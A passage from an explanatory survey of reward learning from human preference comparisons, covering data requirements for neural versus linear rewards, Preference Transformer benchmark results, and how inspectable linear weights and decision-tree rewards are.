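up to constants, where d is the number of inputs and β measures smoothness. With ten inputs and β = 2, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the guaranteed squared error takes 128 times as many comparisons. For a linear score with no misfit, it takes twice as many. The rate for networks is a worst case over all rewards of that smoothness, and a reward with a simpler structure may need far less data.

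Luo and colleagues also show that clear preferences help. If the best option usually wins by a wide margin, it still scores highest under a moderately wrong reward. This benefit applies to any way of estimating the reward, including a linear one, but they study choices between single actions, not whole trajectories.

Experiments have given mixed results. EARS needed fewer comparisons than a network trained on raw measurements, while adding one neural feature improved predictions for nearly all the drivers in the study by Katz and colleagues. In both cases, the models differed in their inputs or features as well as their flexibility.

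### Transformers with learned step weights

A network that scores steps separately still counts every step equally and ignores what came before. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) drops both assumptions. It uses a transformer to read a segment and give each step a reward r_t and an importance c_t. The reward depends on everything up to step t, and the importance depends on the whole segment. The score is Σc_t r_t, as in the method of Gao and colleagues, but the network learns the importances from the comparisons instead of from an expert demonstration.

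Kim and colleagues labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per task themselves. They trained policies on fixed datasets with the learned rewards and evaluated the policies by each benchmark's own reward or success rate. The table shows averages over four datasets per group and eight runs.

| Reward used in training | Maze navigation | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
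| Neural step reward | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

The gain is large in the mazes, where the direction of travel matters, and small for the robot arm. With 300 answers, a simulated one-legged robot also learned to do double backflips using the transformer, but not using the step reward. A double backflip requires counting rotations, so adding a running count to the state might have helped the simpler model too.

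These answers came from people, so nobody knows whether the score behind them was linear. Kim and colleagues also used simulated labels based on summed step rewards, which the simpler models also assume. On some easy tasks, those models did better with the simulated labels than with human ones, which suggests that simulated labels can make a model that shares their assumptions look better than it would with human labels. The study included no linear score with hand-made features.

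The robot also maximises a different total from the one the transformer learns from the comparisons. The importances c_t help to explain the comparisons, but during policy training each step receives only r_t.

### How easy the weights are to inspect

With a few named features, a designer can read a linear score directly. Weights of (1, −1) mean that one close step cancels one metre, and someone who knows the task can object to that trade-off. A positive weight on collisions is easy to spot. Adding squares and products of the features makes the score harder to read. With 65 terms built from ten features, the effect of changing one feature depends on 11 weights and on the values of all ten features.

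Even a short list of weights can mislead if features are correlated. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) considers responses with two qualities, such as truthfulness and instruction-following. If the differences between responses are normally distributed and the two qualities are uncorrelated, half of all pairs contain a response that is better on one quality and worse on the other. With a correlation of 0.9, only 14 per cent do. The fitted weights then depend heavily on those few pairs and vary more between datasets, so a small weight is weak evidence that the person doesn't care about that quality.

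Reading a linear score's weights is of little use if nobody knows what the features mean. A linear head on a language model has thousands of weights, one for each internal number, and none corresponds to a named quality that a person could approve or reject. Adding learned features can also change what the weight on a named feature means, as with the drivers whose weight on heading partly cancelled a neural feature.

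Trees can be inspected in a different way, because their learned features are readable rules. In the driving task that failed with human labels, Bewley and Lecue found leaves that penalised the car for leaving a narrow band and others that rewarded it for facing away from the goal. They traced the band to the recorded runs, because in most of the runs that reached the goal, the car drove straight ahead. In the aircraft study, a tree with 17 leaves learned the altitude limit of 50 but not the ideal distance of 20, since its lowest split on distance was at 43.3. Its low reward for flying too low was based on 30 steps in four trajectories, and the researchers could list the comparisons that produced it.

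These examples show that a readable score can help locate an error and suggest what data to collect. However, the researchers who built the trees also read them, and in the aircraft study they knew the true reward. These studies did not test whether a pilot or a robot's owner would spot the same errors.
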